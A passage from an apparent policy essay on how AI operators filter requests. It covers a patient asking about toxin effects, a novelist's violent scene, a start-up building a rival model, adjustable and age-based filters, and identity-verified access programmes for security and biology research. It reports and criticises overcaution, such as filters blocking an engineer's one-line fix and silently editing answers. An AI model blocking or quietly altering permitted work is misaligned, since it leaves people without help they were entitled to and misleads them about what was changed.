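The risk to other people is close to zero, because the patient is asking about the toxin's effects, not how to make it. A visible switch to Opus 5 would probably do the patient very little harm. A block would be worse, especially if the patient already had symptoms. A silent edit could be worst of all, because trouble with swallowing or breathing can begin weeks after an injection, and if a filter removed that warning, the patient might see no reason to call a doctor.

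If the same patient asked how to purify the toxin, the operator should refuse, because being ill is a good reason to want safety information but not a production method.

A novelist who asks for a murder scene harms nobody, and adult readers can close the book. Anthropic forbids users to "promote, trivialize, or glorify graphic violence", which leaves room for a serious scene, but a classifier may not distinguish it from a prohibited one. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed a harder case, writing that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide.

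If a novelist's murderer built a bomb and the novelist wanted every measurement to be correct, the operator would have a real safety reason to step in. Its system could then write the scene without the measurements, which most novels don't need, and tell the novelist that it had left them out.

An operator that simply dislikes violent fiction may refuse to write it, as long as it is open about refusing. If it quietly toned down a novelist's scene instead, the novelist would waste time rewording the request to fix what looked like weak writing.

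**A start-up asks for help building a rival model.** This is the hardest of the three cases because Anthropic has given both safety and commercial reasons for limiting such help. When it amended the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic said these safeguards were "no longer different in nature" from the others. They do now work the same way, since users see a fallback in each case, but the reasons for them still differ.

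If Anthropic wants to stop dangerous models, it should consider how safely a start-up works and let careful competitors qualify for help. It can refuse all competitors if its aim is to protect sales, but it should say so before the start-up pays and shouldn't extend the refusal to students with small models. A start-up that doesn't know which reason applies can't tell whether better safety practices would make a difference.

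### Adjustable filters and age settings

Microsoft and AWS already let business customers adjust many of their filters, so operators and users have options between a single filter for everyone and no filter at all. A publisher and a school each know their audience better than Microsoft does, and the publisher can allow graphic violence in a writing tool while the school blocks it in a homework helper.

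But this gives control to the business, and the novelist who uses the publisher's tool still has no say. Unusually, GitHub lets individual subscribers choose their own setting for code that matches public repositories. A chat service could offer adults a similar choice for violence, swearing or sexual content, and keep fixed limits on weapons and child abuse material. People with bad intentions would pick the loosest setting, but for fiction that would do little harm. The operator would still have a lot of influence through the default, because many people never change their settings.

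Age-based settings can protect children without restricting every adult. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour. It gives accounts that seem to belong to under-18s a stricter version that limits graphic violence and excludes romantic or sexual role play. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie.

Even a fairly accurate age estimate would misclassify many people. If a service has 100 million adult users and wrongly treats 3% of them as children, three million adults will have to show their faces or accept the children's version. Anthropic avoids this problem in its own app by admitting only adults. But it then can't easily justify a rule for Claude's ordinary users as protecting children, except by arguing that some children lie about their age.

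### Verified access for security work

Operators can also loosen a filter for people who prove who they are and what they do. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which since 6 October has had three levels:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
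| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Default user limit | None, but individual access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Only paying customers qualify. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also has to give its legal name, address and registration number. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, photocopies, digital driving licences and student cards are not accepted. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that an outside company called Persona keeps the ID and selfie. Anthropic can look at them, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them.

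Anthropic also keeps participants' data to look for misuse. Organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Access covers only a customer's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients. Organisations must also confirm security measures, such as replacing the keys that give software access to Claude at least every seven days.

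Approval doesn't remove every restriction. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic's message to one successful applicant, says that the approval covers only the uses described in the application and that Anthropic can narrow or revoke it. Anthropic acknowledges that it may still block approved users by mistake. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

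The engineer at ./techtipsy also objected to the wait, the identity check and the loss of data-retention exemptions. The last complaint is overstated for organisations covered by the exception. The engineer has a stronger complaint about being blocked while making a one-line fix, since Anthropic tells customers that they don't need verification for everyday work such as fixing known problems. The programme's page doesn't answer that complaint. A verification programme can make such errors easier for the operator to tolerate, because the operator can send people to an application form instead of correcting the filter.

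Identity checks also create a privacy risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that since 8 July the company's privacy policy has allowed it to demand ID and selfies from some ordinary users too. The data can include facial measurements, which people can't change after a leak as they could a password. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that these measurements are legally biometric data in some places.

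### Verified access for biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers researchers looser biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The most capable of these, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, Mythos 5.2 users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic is developing a system that would run the same safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which would suit drug companies with confidential data.

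OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI selects them based partly on their biosafety and security controls. It admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

There is a good scientific argument for checking the person as well as the request. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) point out in *Know Your Scientist* that nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a filter that inspects protein designs will miss unfamiliar threats. They propose a system modelled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, and operators would monitor how the scientists used the tools.

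A university can judge a biologist's work far better than a chatbot company can. But a system that relies on institutions favours people who belong to one. A retired virologist or a researcher at a small start-up might have an equally good reason to ask but nobody to vouch for them. An institution's approval also can't rule out a dangerous insider.

Mill's advice on selling poisons applies well to this problem. He thought it fair to require sellers to record each buyer's name and stated purpose, because this would discourage poisoners without stopping anyone else. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make lawful purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. Defense Access is closer to the record of buyers, at least for someone with a passport and a paid account, while OpenAI's biology programme is closer to the doctor's certificate.

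Verifying users before giving them fuller access may be reasonable when they want to write exploits or redesign a virus. But a migraine patient or a novelist shouldn't have to show a passport, so they benefit only if the operator also makes its ordinary filter more accurate.
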